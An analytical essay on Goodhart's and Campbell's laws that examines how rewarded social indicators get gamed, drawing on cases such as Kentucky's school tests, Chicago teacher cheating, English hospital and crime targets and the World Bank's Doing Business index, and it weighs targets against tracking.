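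El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results about how the correlation between a measure and its goal changes among the top scorers, mostly assuming that the measure's error is independent of the goal. If the error and the goal both follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail) that is thicker than the goal's, the correlation can become negative, in which case selecting more strictly does harm. With such an error, a measure that correlates .9 with the goal may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower than about the top half. They calculate that choosing the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of .99995, which few social indicators could come anywhere near.

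Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, summarise the results for independent errors according to which tail is heavy:

| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | Light tail | The measure stays informative and the goal keeps improving |
| Light tail | Light tail | The measure becomes less informative, but the goal keeps improving |
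| Light tail | Heavy tail | The goal stops short of its best value |
| Heavy tail | Heavy tail | It depends on which tail is heavier |

They then drop the assumption of independence for two cases, both with a light-tailed goal. When the goal and the error are normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still keeps improving, even if the two are correlated. Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. As officials select for scores above a higher and higher threshold $m$, the expected value of the goal approaches

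$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{\beta-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a higher $\beta$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$, $\beta = 3$ and $m = 100$, the expected value is about 1/10,000, compared with 1 for a random choice. Selection has found almost the worst cases there are. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes this worse, because a very large error then has to come from an even lower value of the goal.

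This case could resemble gaming, if the public bodies that achieve the least inflate their figures the most. But it is one constructed example, and the proof does not cover heavy-tailed goals. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), which applies the tail results to AI systems, acknowledges that the proofs hold only for specific families of distributions. It adds that nobody can tell in advance which case applies if the goal is hard to define exactly. Governments have a similar problem with social indicators, because they need accurate data on the goal to learn how extreme the errors are, and if they had those data for every programme, they would not need the indicator.

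### Can an indicator be the goal itself?

If the problem comes from gaps between the indicator and the goal, a government could try to reward the goal itself. An indicator identical to the goal would have no error, so it could not improve unless the goal did too.

Campbell describes an education experiment in Texarkana in which schools paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the final test, and argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Their defence is consistent, but only because they narrowed the goal to the test score. The programme existed to provide extra teaching for children whose education had fallen behind, and few people would say that memorising answers had achieved that.

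The argument is harder to dismiss when the indicator really does define the outcome. An election is the clearest case, since the winner is whoever gets the most votes. Yet Campbell used the Chicago vote count as his example of a figure that people had tried hard to corrupt. The true number of valid votes defines the winner, but officials announce a record of that number, which someone can falsify. Similarly, even if a government's only goal is to reduce infant mortality, a hospital can record a death just after birth as a stillbirth.

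Even if the records were perfect too, a police chief whose pay depended only on the true number of crimes could still press for a permanent night-time curfew. The indicator would be free of corruption, but the distortion that Campbell warned about would remain. To prevent it, the goal would have to include everything else that policing affects, weighted to match what residents want, and no composite has met that condition.

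The argument therefore works best for narrow goals with few side effects, when the people who keep the records have no stake in the results. If a city wants to replace its lead water pipes and an outside inspector counts the new ones, a contractor can hardly raise the count without replacing pipes.

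## What happened when public statistics became targets

A target can improve a condition and still make the statistic that records it unreliable, so researchers can't tell from that statistic alone whether the target worked. They need a second measure of the same condition whose results nobody gains by improving. For American schools, that measure has usually been NAEP, a federal test given to samples of pupils, because schools have little to gain from their results on it.

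### Kentucky's school tests

In 1992 Kentucky introduced a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and used the results to reward some schools and penalise others. Scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of the rise was learning and how much was score inflation. If pupils were reading better, they should also have done better on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). But Education Week reported that fourth-grade reading scores climbed sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 while slipping slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the KIRIS gains "bogus". He described a similar pattern in Texas, where minority students made large gains on the state's high-stakes test in the 1990s and much smaller ones on NAEP.

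Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* gives a more charitable explanation of the gap in Texas. When schools teach a state's curriculum well, scores on a test built around that curriculum should rise more than scores on a general test. This could explain a slower rise on NAEP. It less easily explains a fall in Kentucky's NAEP reading scores, unless the state's curriculum left out much of what NAEP tests in reading.

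In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers about the first score gains in their schools. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test much more than improved knowledge or skills. Familiarity raises scores on any new test for a few years, so some of the rise would probably have happened without rewards.

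Kentucky's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP later rose, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. But over those four years, schools also increased the share of pupils they excluded from the test because of disabilities or limited English, from 3.9 to 8.9 percent. If the additional 5 percent would have scored 40 points below the rest (an invented figure), including them would have cut the gain to about 3.8 points, which would not be statistically significant.

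Although the state test, KIRIS, had exaggerated progress, it was still useful for checking the NAEP gains. The pupils excluded from NAEP had taken KIRIS, so Lauress Wise could use it to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. According to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), the gains were as large as first reported.

Kentucky's KIRIS series failed as a record of change between 1992 and 1994, but a real improvement followed. It is unclear whether the rewards contributed to it, because the same reform also raised academic standards, according to the Hoover Institution. KIRIS was also expensive, and the Hoover Institution cites an estimate of \$120 million to \$254 million for the 1995–96 school year. By 1998 the legislature had replaced it with another test, ending the series after six years. One of the state's technical advisers told Education Week that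 a direct comparison of the two tests was "fraught with problems".

### State tests since 2009

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much broader comparison than the Kentucky evidence, which covers one state over a few years. It matches two-year changes on state accountability tests with two-year changes on NAEP in fourth- and eighth-grade reading and mathematics. The 628 matched pairs cover 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic interval of 2019 to 2022. On average, the state tests showed 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years than NAEP did.

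That is small for a single interval, but over ten years it would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, enough to make a typical pupil appear to have moved from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gap can also change the direction of the measured trend. From 2015 to 2024, the estimated average two-year change was −0.018 on NAEP and +0.029 on state tests.

State tests still contain information about learning. After allowing for errors in linking one year's test to the next, reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of between .74 and .83 between true changes on the two kinds of test. Their model uses this to predict the NAEP change in a state from the change on its own test. Let $d_T$ be the state-test change, let $\bar d_T$ and $\bar d_N$ be the average changes on the two tests, and let $k$ be a factor that shrinks the state's difference from the average:

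$$\hat d_N = \bar d_N + k\,(d_T - \bar d_T)$$

For 2015 to 2024, their estimates imply a $k$ of about .26. If a state's own test rises by 0.10 standard deviations, the predicted change on NAEP is −0.018 + .26 × 0.071, or almost zero. A state could therefore report a respectable gain in reading when the best guess is that its pupils did no better on NAEP.

The table gives the typical error of five ways of estimating the true NAEP change in a state over that period.

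| Estimate | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State-test change at face value | 0.087 |
| State-test change minus the average gap | 0.074 |
| NAEP change as published | 0.047 |
| State-test change after shrinking | 0.033 |
| State test and NAEP combined | 0.027 |

At face value, the state test is the worst guide. After shrinking, it is more accurate than NAEP, whose two-year changes are noisy because it tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject. This advantage is less impressive than it looks because true changes differ so little between states that assuming the national average for every state would give an error of about 0.040. The correction also depends on NAEP for the averages and the shrinking factor.

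The long-run record is worse than the two-year record because states keep changing their tests. Only 64 percent of possible two-year comparisons used an unchanged scale, and only 17 percent did between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests.

reardon and colleagues don't attribute the gap to one cause. Teaching to the test, cheating and selective exclusion of pupils could all produce it, and so could real progress on material that NAEP doesn't cover. Nor did they compare states with accountability tests to states without them, so their results say little about whether rewarding scores made pupils learn more.

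### Cheating in Chicago

Teachers can inflate scores through test preparation without breaking any rule. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked instead for teachers and administrators who had altered their pupils' answer sheets. They used the results of Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 on the Iowa Test, a standardised test of basic skills. Their method combined two signs of cheating, unexpected swings in a classroom's scores and suspicious patterns in its answers. Luck could explain why a class's scores jumped one year and fell back the next, but not why many of its pupils gave the same run of answers to difficult questions.

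Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators on standardized tests occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to small changes in incentives. A constant amount of cheating would not affect the city's trend in test scores, but when incentives change the amount, the trend moves without any change in what pupils know. Cheating distorts comparisons between classrooms more, because a few cheating classrooms barely raise the city average but can make up much of the group with the largest gains.

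*Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt's companion paper, reports what happened when the school system retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision in spring 2002. Scores fell steeply in the classrooms the method had flagged. They held steady in randomly chosen classrooms, so the retest was not simply harder. They also held steady in classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers. This last comparison is the most informative, because scores in those classrooms should have fallen too if large gains were mostly luck.

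Some of Chicago's most impressive results were therefore real and some were fraudulent, and the published scores didn't show which were which. The studies don't establish whether the city's pupils as a whole learned more under the incentives.

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) disputes the usual view that high stakes inflate test scores and blames lax security instead. The Chicago evidence partly supports both views, because cheating responded to incentives but vanished when outsiders supervised the test.

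### Hospital waiting times in England

England's National Health Service provides the best evidence that a target can work. In 2000 a patient could wait up to 18 months for planned treatment such as a hip replacement. The government cut the permitted maximum to 15 months in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004, 6 in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics. Under a regime that critics called "targets and terror", the government published star ratings for hospitals, and managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs.

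A national policy usually leaves nobody outside it to compare with, but Scotland had the same kind of health service and didn't adopt the regime. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used it to estimate what would have happened in England anyway. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the shares of English patients facing a long wait before and after the policy, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the Scottish shares, the estimated effect is

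$$(E_1-E_0)-(S_1-S_0)$$

In an invented example, if the share of patients with long waits falls from 25 to 10 percent in England and from 25 to 20 percent in Scotland, the estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, a reduction of 10 percentage points. Propper and colleagues made this comparison for waits of more than 6, 9 and 12 months. Their results differed between published and unpublished data, but in both, England's target regime reduced long waits relative to Scotland, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

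The comparison with Scotland removes the effect of anything that happened in both countries, but not the effect of doctors or operating theatres that only England added. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* found that successful efforts usually combine several measures, and that England in the 2000s was increasing the supply of care as well as setting targets. The targets may have worked largely because hospitals had the means to meet them honestly.

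England also required hospital emergency departments to treat patients within four hours. A hospital could meet that limit by sending people home too early or by neglecting patients elsewhere. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the predicted side effects.

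Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, were much more sceptical. They argued that government by targets takes a part of performance to stand for the whole and assumes that gaming doesn't matter. Waiting times were among the few good measures available, while for most of the clinical quality of health care there were no usable data at all. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they set out four situations that look identical when a hospital reports that it has met its targets:

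- Care is as good as the government wanted, whether or not anyone measures it.
- Measured care is good, but at the expense of care that nobody measures.
- Staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
- Staff have missed the target and concealed it.

The last two both happened in New Zealand, which gave its emergency departments a six-hour limit. Staff in at least four health districts gamed it by discharging patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or by stopping the clock while people were still waiting.

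These criticisms don't contradict the favourable studies. Bevan and Hood show that the reported figures can't prove success by themselves, but Propper and colleagues used Scotland as a comparison, and Kelman and Friedman looked for harm elsewhere in the hospital. Kelman and Friedman could only detect side effects that showed up in the data, however, and Bevan and Hood were worried about neglect in care that wasn't measured. Deaths are a useful check because a hospital can't easily misreport them. Davies writes in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog* that there is good evidence that the four-hour target substantially reduced mortality.

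Ambulance response times are weaker evidence, because the ambulance services recorded the times themselves and had a reason to understate them. England was the only UK country to include response times in star ratings, and the only one to meet its target.

Overall, patients in England very probably waited less because of the regime. The published series correctly showed the direction of change, but readers could be confident of that only because other evidence agreed.

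### Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

For years, ministers and police chiefs had judged forces in England and Wales partly by their recorded crime. The police decide whether a victim's report becomes a recorded crime, so the forces under pressure also produced the figures used to judge them. In late 2013, serving and former officers told MPs that some forces were routinely manipulating the figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014).

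The Crime Survey for England and Wales gave an independent check. It asks a sample of the public about crimes against them and whether they told the police, and the police have no control over the answers. Let $N_t$ be the number of offences in year $t$, $p_t$ the share that victims report and $q_t$ the share of those reports that the police record. The published figure is then

$$x_t = N_t\,p_t\,q_t$$

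The survey estimates $N_t$ and $p_t$, so dividing recorded crime by $N_t p_t$ gives $q_t$, the share of reported offences that the police record. Suppose burglaries reported to the police fall from 500 to 400 while recorded burglaries fall from 450 to 320. Reports are down 20 percent, but recorded burglaries are down 29 percent because the police recorded 90 percent of reports in the first year and 80 percent in the second. The comparison works only for offences that both sources cover, which excludes murder and crimes against shops, for instance, because the survey can't cover them.

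By 2014 the police figures and the survey had been diverging for about a decade, and the Office for National Statistics had suggested that the police might be understating crime. In January that year the UK Statistics Authority, the official regulator, withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from recorded crime. *Police crime figures can't be trusted*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, quotes the Authority's report as citing "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might be unreliable. The Authority's chair, Andrew Dilnot, told the Public Administration Select Committee that a monitoring report early in the 2010s had raised concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. The committee blamed numerical targets for eroding data quality.

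A gap between two series doesn't prove manipulation, because poor training, or officers who find the paperwork tedious, could also lower $q_t$. The officers' testimony makes manipulation a likely part of the explanation, but the survey doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Crime had nevertheless fallen. The survey, which kept its quality mark, showed a decline, and the UK Government noted in its reply to the committee that hospitals were also admitting fewer people injured in assaults. The police series also showed a fall but probably exaggerated it. It is much harder to tell whether the targets contributed to the fall in crime than whether they affected hospital waits, because there was no similar police force without targets to compare with the rest.

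Repairing the series was slow. The Authority set 16 requirements for restoring the quality mark. In February 2015, 13 months after the withdrawal, the National Statistician was still reporting "good progress" on them (Pullinger, 2015, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*). *Statistics on Police Recorded Crime in Northern Ireland* (UK Statistics Authority, 2015) explains that the Authority also reassessed the equivalent statistics for Northern Ireland as a result.

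### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report combined scores on ten topics, such as starting a business and paying taxes, into a ranking of the world's economies. Verdict (2021) describes it as one of the most influential statistics in investment apart from national accounts. Leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin based national targets on it, and the Bank made some loans conditional on a better rank.

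A government could raise its ranking by simplifying its rules for every firm, or by simplifying only what the Bank measured. The Bank's questionnaires described a standard hypothetical company, usually in the country's largest business city, so a rule change that helped such a company would raise the score even if most real firms never benefited.

Governments could also put pressure on the people who supplied the answers, many of them local lawyers and accountants. A panel of outside economists, commissioned by the Bank to review the index, described several such cases in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). The Financial Express' *External review unearths deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings* (2021) quotes the panel on "a pattern of government efforts to interfere".

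The Bank's own staff also came under pressure. In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), found that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to find ways to raise China's score. At the time, the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, and China was expected to play a key role. Georgieva told Devex that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her.

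The 2018 edition of Doing Business gave China a score of 65.3 and ranked it 78th, much as in the previous year, according to Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021). The corrected data would have put it 85th. Countries' scores were close together, so altering a few answers could move a country several places. The 2020 edition also contained irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

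The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes three layers of review, after which the team discussed the data with senior managers and circulated them within the Bank. These checks can catch a junior analyst's mistake, but they offer little protection against pressure from the organisation's leaders.

The Doing Business rankings got governments to act. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* recognised their "powerful motivational effect", and some of the resulting reforms presumably made it easier to do business. But the investigations had no equivalent of NAEP or the Crime Survey to show how much conditions had changed for firms in general.

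The index was also a questionable goal. The Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021) reports that the panel recommended adding indicators of what governments do to support business. Without them, a country could raise its score by abolishing a rule and lose no points for the protection the rule had provided.

The index was unreliable as a record of change, to an unknown extent. Four countries' data could be corrected because investigators knew which figures to examine, but nobody could correct any answers that a lawyer had quietly adjusted under pressure from a ministry. The World Bank ended the report in September 2021, calling trust in its research "vital" (World Bank, 2021).

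The panel also wanted the Bank to drop the country rankings and stop selling governments advice on improving their scores. One panel member, Justin Sandefur, told Devex that the index "was doomed to political interference". Paul Cadario, a former Bank official, thought there would have been less gaming without the ranking. He is probably right, but publishing scores without ranks might also have prompted fewer reforms.

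### Weighing the cases

| Case | Did the condition improve? | Could the published series show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky reading, 1992–94 | Apparently not | No |
| State tests, 2015–24 | On average, slightly worse on NAEP | Only after correction using NAEP |
| Chicago schools | In some classrooms; unknown overall | Not without a check for cheating |
| English hospital waits | Yes, and the targets probably helped | Direction yes, size uncertain |
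| Recorded crime | Yes, for unclear reasons | Direction yes, size no |
| Doing Business | Unknown | No |

Every series lost some of its value as a record, as Campbell's law predicts. The effects on the conditions being measured varied much more. English hospitals fit the model in which a reward produces both real work and gaming, and patients were better off. In Kentucky, the first two years look like gaming and test practice, with little real work.

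The difference may lie partly in what each target measured. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so a hospital that really shortens them achieves part of what the target was for. A reading test samples a few of the things a good reader can do, and a teacher can drill those without improving the rest. English hospitals were also getting more resources, which made honest improvement easier. With so few cases, though, this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

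These cases are not a fair sample of all targets. Journalists report a law firm's investigation or a retest of suspected cheats, but rarely a target that staff met honestly. Suppose 20 of every 100 targets badly corrupt their statistics, and researchers and journalists write about 80 percent of those but only 10 percent of the others. They will publish 16 stories of corruption and 8 of success. A reader relying on those stories would conclude that two thirds of targets go wrong, when the true figure is one fifth.

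Undetected gaming has the opposite effect, making failure look rarer than it is. Jacob and Levitt's estimate of 4 to 5 percent is a minimum because careful cheats leave fewer traces, and some targets that seem to have worked may have been gamed without anyone noticing. If 20 of the 80 apparently honest targets in the example were gamed, the real failure rate is 40 percent. Most of the evidence also comes from places where researchers can compare official figures with a federal test, a large victim survey or a similar country next door. Officials there may be more honest than officials elsewhere because they can expect that someone may check their figures.

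## Who favours targets, who favours tracking, and how to separate the uses

The evidence from schools, hospitals and police forces doesn't settle whether governments should attach rewards to social indicators, because a target can be worth having even if it ruins the statistic. Some people think an indicator is wasted unless somebody has to act on it. Others would use indicators only to inform public debate, and a third group accepts both uses if governments keep them separate.

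### The case for targets

The strongest advocates of targets in the United States belonged to the results-based accountability movement of the 1990s, which objected to governments judging programmes by procedure. Under the old welfare programme, for example, the federal government could penalise states for mistakes in deciding who was eligible, but a state could get every decision right without making any family better off. *Social Indicators and Public Policy in the Age of Devolution*, a report for the University of Wisconsin's poverty institute (Brown and Corbett 1997), describes the reformers' proposal to give managers more freedom in how they worked in exchange for accountability for results.

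The Harvard Family Research Project's guide to indicators for such systems recommends recording a starting level for each indicator, comparing later results with an expected level, and making somebody responsible for collecting the data. Oregon had the oldest and most developed state programme, with more than 90 benchmarks for personal well-being, quality of life and the economy. Its agencies had to use the benchmarks to justify their budgets. When a budget shortfall forced them to plan cuts of 20 percent, they could win back some of the money for programmes directly linked to a benchmark. This gave agencies a strong reason to pay attention to the benchmarks, but also a reason to exaggerate the links.

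Cost was another argument for using indicators. Koshel (1997) recalls in *Indicators as Tools for Managing and Evaluating Programs* that the large federal experiments on welfare and job training in the 1960s and 1970s were expensive, took years and often had inconclusive results. As money for evaluation became scarce, interest grew in indicators as a quick and fairly cheap measure of public agencies' performance. But an indicator can't replace an experiment. Even the Harvard guide calls indicators a "red flag" that shows where to look further, because they don't explain why a result occurred.

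### The case for tracking

Eleanor Sheldon and Robert Parke argued in 1975 that social indicators cannot measure the effectiveness of programmes, because other things affect them too. American politicians still claim credit or assign blame for changes in them all the time. According to Brown and Corbett, people praised or blamed the president's policies for every change in the teenage birth rate, though it wasn't clear that those policies had affected it. Koshel notes that both advocates and opponents of more spending on family planning can cite a rise in teenage pregnancy to support their case.

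Albert Biderman distinguished the intelligence that officials need for operating decisions from the enlightenment of the public, and thought social indicators were better suited to enlightenment. Citizens need the national poverty rate to judge whether the government is neglecting poverty, for example, but it is little help to a welfare office deciding how many caseworkers to hire. The office needs detailed figures on its own cases and costs. The Social Science Research Council's centre for social indicators took a similar view in the 1970s. It valued indicators mainly for what they revealed about social change, and wanted to protect them from political influences that might distort the results.

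Indicators can influence policy without rewards or penalties attached, although people may ignore information that has no consequences. The planning scholar Judith Innes found that indicators had affected policy mainly by framing problems, rather than by showing officials which option to choose. Jones, Mair and colleagues, in *Indicators for Sustainable Prosperity*, quote an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People had always known individuals who were out of work, but with the unemployment rates that appeared around 1900, they could see unemployment as a condition of society for which there might be collective responsibility. This change did not depend on paying anyone to reduce unemployment.

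An indicator's framing can also distort policy through what it omits, even when no rewards are attached to it. Jones and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom's official well-being statistics leave out art and culture, perhaps because they are hard to measure, and that policymakers may therefore neglect both.

### Five uses and their demands

Brown and Corbett come closest to saying that both uses are legitimate if governments keep them apart. They value every use of indicators, but warn that a figure good enough for one use may be unsuitable for another. They nest five uses inside one another, with description on the outside and evaluation at the centre. Each inner use is generally more demanding than the ones around it. The table adapts their example of child poverty.

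| Use | Example | What the use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Researchers study how the rate varies over time and between groups | Comparable measurements |
| Monitoring | Officials watch for a rise that calls for action | Up-to-date figures on something policy can change |
| Setting goals | A government promises to halve the rate by a certain date | Agreement on the goal |
| Accountability | States gain or lose federal money according to their rates | A figure that one body can move, and safeguards against misreporting |
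| Evaluation | Researchers test whether a policy lowered the rate | An estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

Using an indicator for accountability is much harder than using it to set a goal. A goal can take many organisations many years to reach, but a measure used for accountability has to respond to one body's actions, usually within a short time, and somebody has to remove the effects of everyone else's actions.

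Suppose a county programme lowers the teenage birth rate by 2 percent a year, while other causes move it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 5 percent. If the state pays a bonus whenever a county's rate falls, a county with the programme will earn the bonus about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a county that does nothing. Judging counties on four years of change would raise the chance for the county with the programme to about 79 percent, but its staff would wait four years for their reward.

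Flaws in the data also become more serious when an indicator is used as a target. A slightly wrong poverty rate does little harm in a description of society, but under an accountability scheme it could cost a state millions of dollars. The 1996 welfare law offered up to \$100 million a year to the states that most reduced births outside marriage without raising their abortion rates. According to Brown and Corbett, the quality of abortion data varied widely between states, and five states did not collect any.

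Accountability also leads to easier targets. A goal can be an aspiration, such as having every American child start school ready to learn by the year 2000. But a target tied to aid has to be one that states can realistically reach, because a government can hardly withhold aid from every state where fewer than 100 percent of pupils graduate. The people who face the penalty often help define the measure and set the target, and they want it to be low.

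For example, a school district might expect 80 percent of its pupils to graduate, with a standard deviation of 3 points from year to year due to chance. To have a 95 percent chance of avoiding a penalty, it would have to negotiate a target of about 75 percent. Even if its expected rate later fell to 78 percent, it would still meet the target more than four times in five. Meeting the target would therefore be weak evidence that the district was improving.

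Brown and Corbett use "gaming" for this kind of bias in choosing goals and measures. For example, officials might agree to be judged on how many people leave welfare rather than on how many are poor, and could then meet their target while families became poorer. Brown and Corbett treat data manipulation and exaggerated claims about results as separate problems. They think exaggeration is especially likely when the people under scrutiny also collect the data, which was common when the federal government handed programmes over to the states.

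Evaluation is the most demanding use of indicators. Some evaluators have tried to build indicators into evaluations of programmes that cover a whole community and so leave nobody to compare with. In the Cleveland Community Building Initiative, which began in 1994, councils of residents, businesses and service agencies chose goals for four neighbourhoods. Researchers helped them spell out how each activity was supposed to produce intermediate results and then long-term ones. The evaluators planned to judge the theory by how many of those links appeared in the data. This gives indicators a larger role than Sheldon and Parke would have allowed, but their objection still applies. An economic recovery could produce several of the predicted changes at once, and Brown and Corbett acknowledge that researchers have no strong theory of how communities change.

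### Where the disagreements lie

Whether people agree on goals depends on how specific the goals are. Jones and colleagues compared the sustainable development indicators of the United Kingdom (66 indicators), the European Union (132) and the United Nations (230). Only GDP per person, greenhouse gas emissions and the share of renewable energy appeared in all three sets. All three covered poverty, but the British set concentrated on children in low-income households, while the United Nations set also counted people without access to social protection. If Britain cut social protection but raised the incomes of families with children, poverty could fall on the British measure and rise on the United Nations one.

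Jones and colleagues propose several conflicting sets of indicators, each tied to an explicit vision of a good future, so that nobody mistakes any of them for a neutral description. This would suit public debate but not a system of rewards, because an agency can't pursue all the sets at once. Supporters of targets can partly answer this by letting participants choose their own levels. Under Healthy People 2000, a federal plan with 298 health objectives, each participating state set its own targets. That removes some disputes about how ambitious to be, but not about what to value.

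The two sides are closer on attribution than they first appear, since the Harvard guide also accepts that indicators don't explain results. They differ on whether rewards can begin before anyone has established what caused the results. In the bonus example, rewards would favour effective counties only slightly. That may be tolerable for a small bonus but would be hard to justify if a county's whole budget were at stake.

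The harm from gaming varies too much for either side to be right in general. English hospitals improved under targets, whereas Kentucky's early gains apparently reflected little real learning. A government has good reason to use a target when people value the measured result itself, someone independent can check it, and staff have the means to improve it honestly. Tracking is safer when the measure covers only a small part of the goal and the body being assessed keeps the records.

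The evidence on whether unrewarded information changes anything is also mixed. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) found that earlier alternatives to GDP had limited political influence, and that well-being measures lasted where governments built them into routine operations such as budgeting. But GDP itself began as a narrow measure of output and came to guide policy around the world. Its architects never intended it to become so consequential, according to remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres in Scoop's *United Nations Proposes New Global Dashboard To Measure Progress Beyond GDP*. This suggests that information can have great influence without a formal reward, and that publishing a figure only for information doesn't stop it from becoming a target.

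Making indicators public can also hold decision-makers to account without rewarding anyone for a score. Jones and colleagues cite a study of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that uses indicators in its decisions. Outsiders could see how the agency was supposed to decide, which made it easier to notice when it decided differently.

However, figures that nobody uses may become less accurate. Brown and Corbett explain that front-line staff often collect data badly when they have no use for them and face no consequences for errors. In 1995, 39 states ran a survey of risky behaviour among young people, and more than 40 percent failed to draw a representative sample. The people who collect a statistic therefore need some reason to get it right, but preferably no stake in whether it rises or falls.

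### Ways of separating the uses

One design adds an audit, which is a second measure of the same condition with no rewards attached. NAEP served this purpose for Kentucky's tests. The gap between the gains on the two measures gives a rough estimate of the gaming, but small samples make it imprecise. Suppose a state gains 6 points on the rewarded test and 2 on the audit, and the audit gain has a standard error of 1.5. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. In a district with a sixteenth as many pupils in the audit sample, the standard error would be 6, and chance could easily explain the same gap. An audit can show that a state's scores are inflated without identifying the districts responsible.

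An audit measure must also stay free of rewards, which may be difficult once it becomes well known. Starting in 1990, states could get their own NAEP results, and 44 took part in 1994, which gave governors some reason to care how their states compared.

Another protection is an independent statistical office, which separates the people who publish the figures from the people whose performance the figures measure. This makes it harder for officials to change a definition or hold back bad news. The Doing Business index had no such protection from the World Bank's own leaders. But even an independent office depends on the records it receives. Police officers decide what to record before a statistician sees the data, and Koshel notes that most American states and localities rely on administrative records because they can't afford a comprehensive system of their own. Independence also doesn't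 stop people from distorting the work itself. Staff at an employment office can still rush interviews to raise their numbers, even if the numbers are reported honestly.

Rotating an indicator's components, or not disclosing them, makes it harder to concentrate on only the ones that are measured. If a reading test covers 5 of 20 topics and teachers know which ones, they can neglect the other 15. If examiners draw the 5 at random after teaching has finished, each topic has a one in four chance of appearing, so teachers have a reason to cover all 20, at least if the topics are equally easy to teach.

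This protects the goal standard but weakens the change standard, because some topics are harder than others. If pupils' average scores on the 20 topics have a standard deviation of 10 points, the random draw alone would give the year-to-year change a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. Examiners can link the years by repeating some secret questions, but the more often they reuse a question, the more likely it is to leak.

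Secrecy is also a poor fit for a national index of well-being. The New Zealand ministry's page *Social Indicators* says each indicator should have broad public support, so that the set will not change regularly. The public can't support components that are kept secret, and rotating them regularly would conflict with the aim of a stable set.

Governments can also set targets for parts of a system and track the whole without rewards. The Harvard guide distinguishes results for a population from results for a programme's own clients. For example, a government could hold a programme accountable for pregnancies among the girls it serves, and only track the county's overall rate. The programme's staff have more influence over their clients than over the county, so the target is fairer. But they could improve their figure by enrolling girls who were unlikely to become pregnant anyway. The county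 rate would then fail to improve, but officials couldn't tell why from that rate alone.

In a composite, gains in the rewarded components can hide neglect of the others. Suppose an index has ten equally weighted components. The two with targets rise by 10 points each, and the other eight fall by 2 points each. The composite rises by 0.4, which looks like slight progress. The government should therefore publish a separate average of the eight unrewarded components, which would show the 2-point fall. Governments that use targets should ideally have both this average, which can reveal neglected work, and an audit measure, which can reveal inflated results.

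### The United Nations and measures beyond GDP

The United Nations is developing a new set of indicators to complement GDP, and its expert group proposes using them for both tracking and accountability. The Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025 at the request of member states. Its final report, published in May 2026, recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators on subjects including peace, health, loneliness, poverty and natural resources. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The group limited the dashboard to outcomes and deliberately left out enabling conditions such as research and state capacity.

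The group also wanted one or a few headline figures, but its members couldn't agree on any. One option they considered would adjust household income per person for inequality. In a simple version, with $y$ as income, $G$ as the country's Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all) and $G_0$ as a reference level, the headline figure could be

$$H = y\,\frac{1-G}{1-G_0}$$

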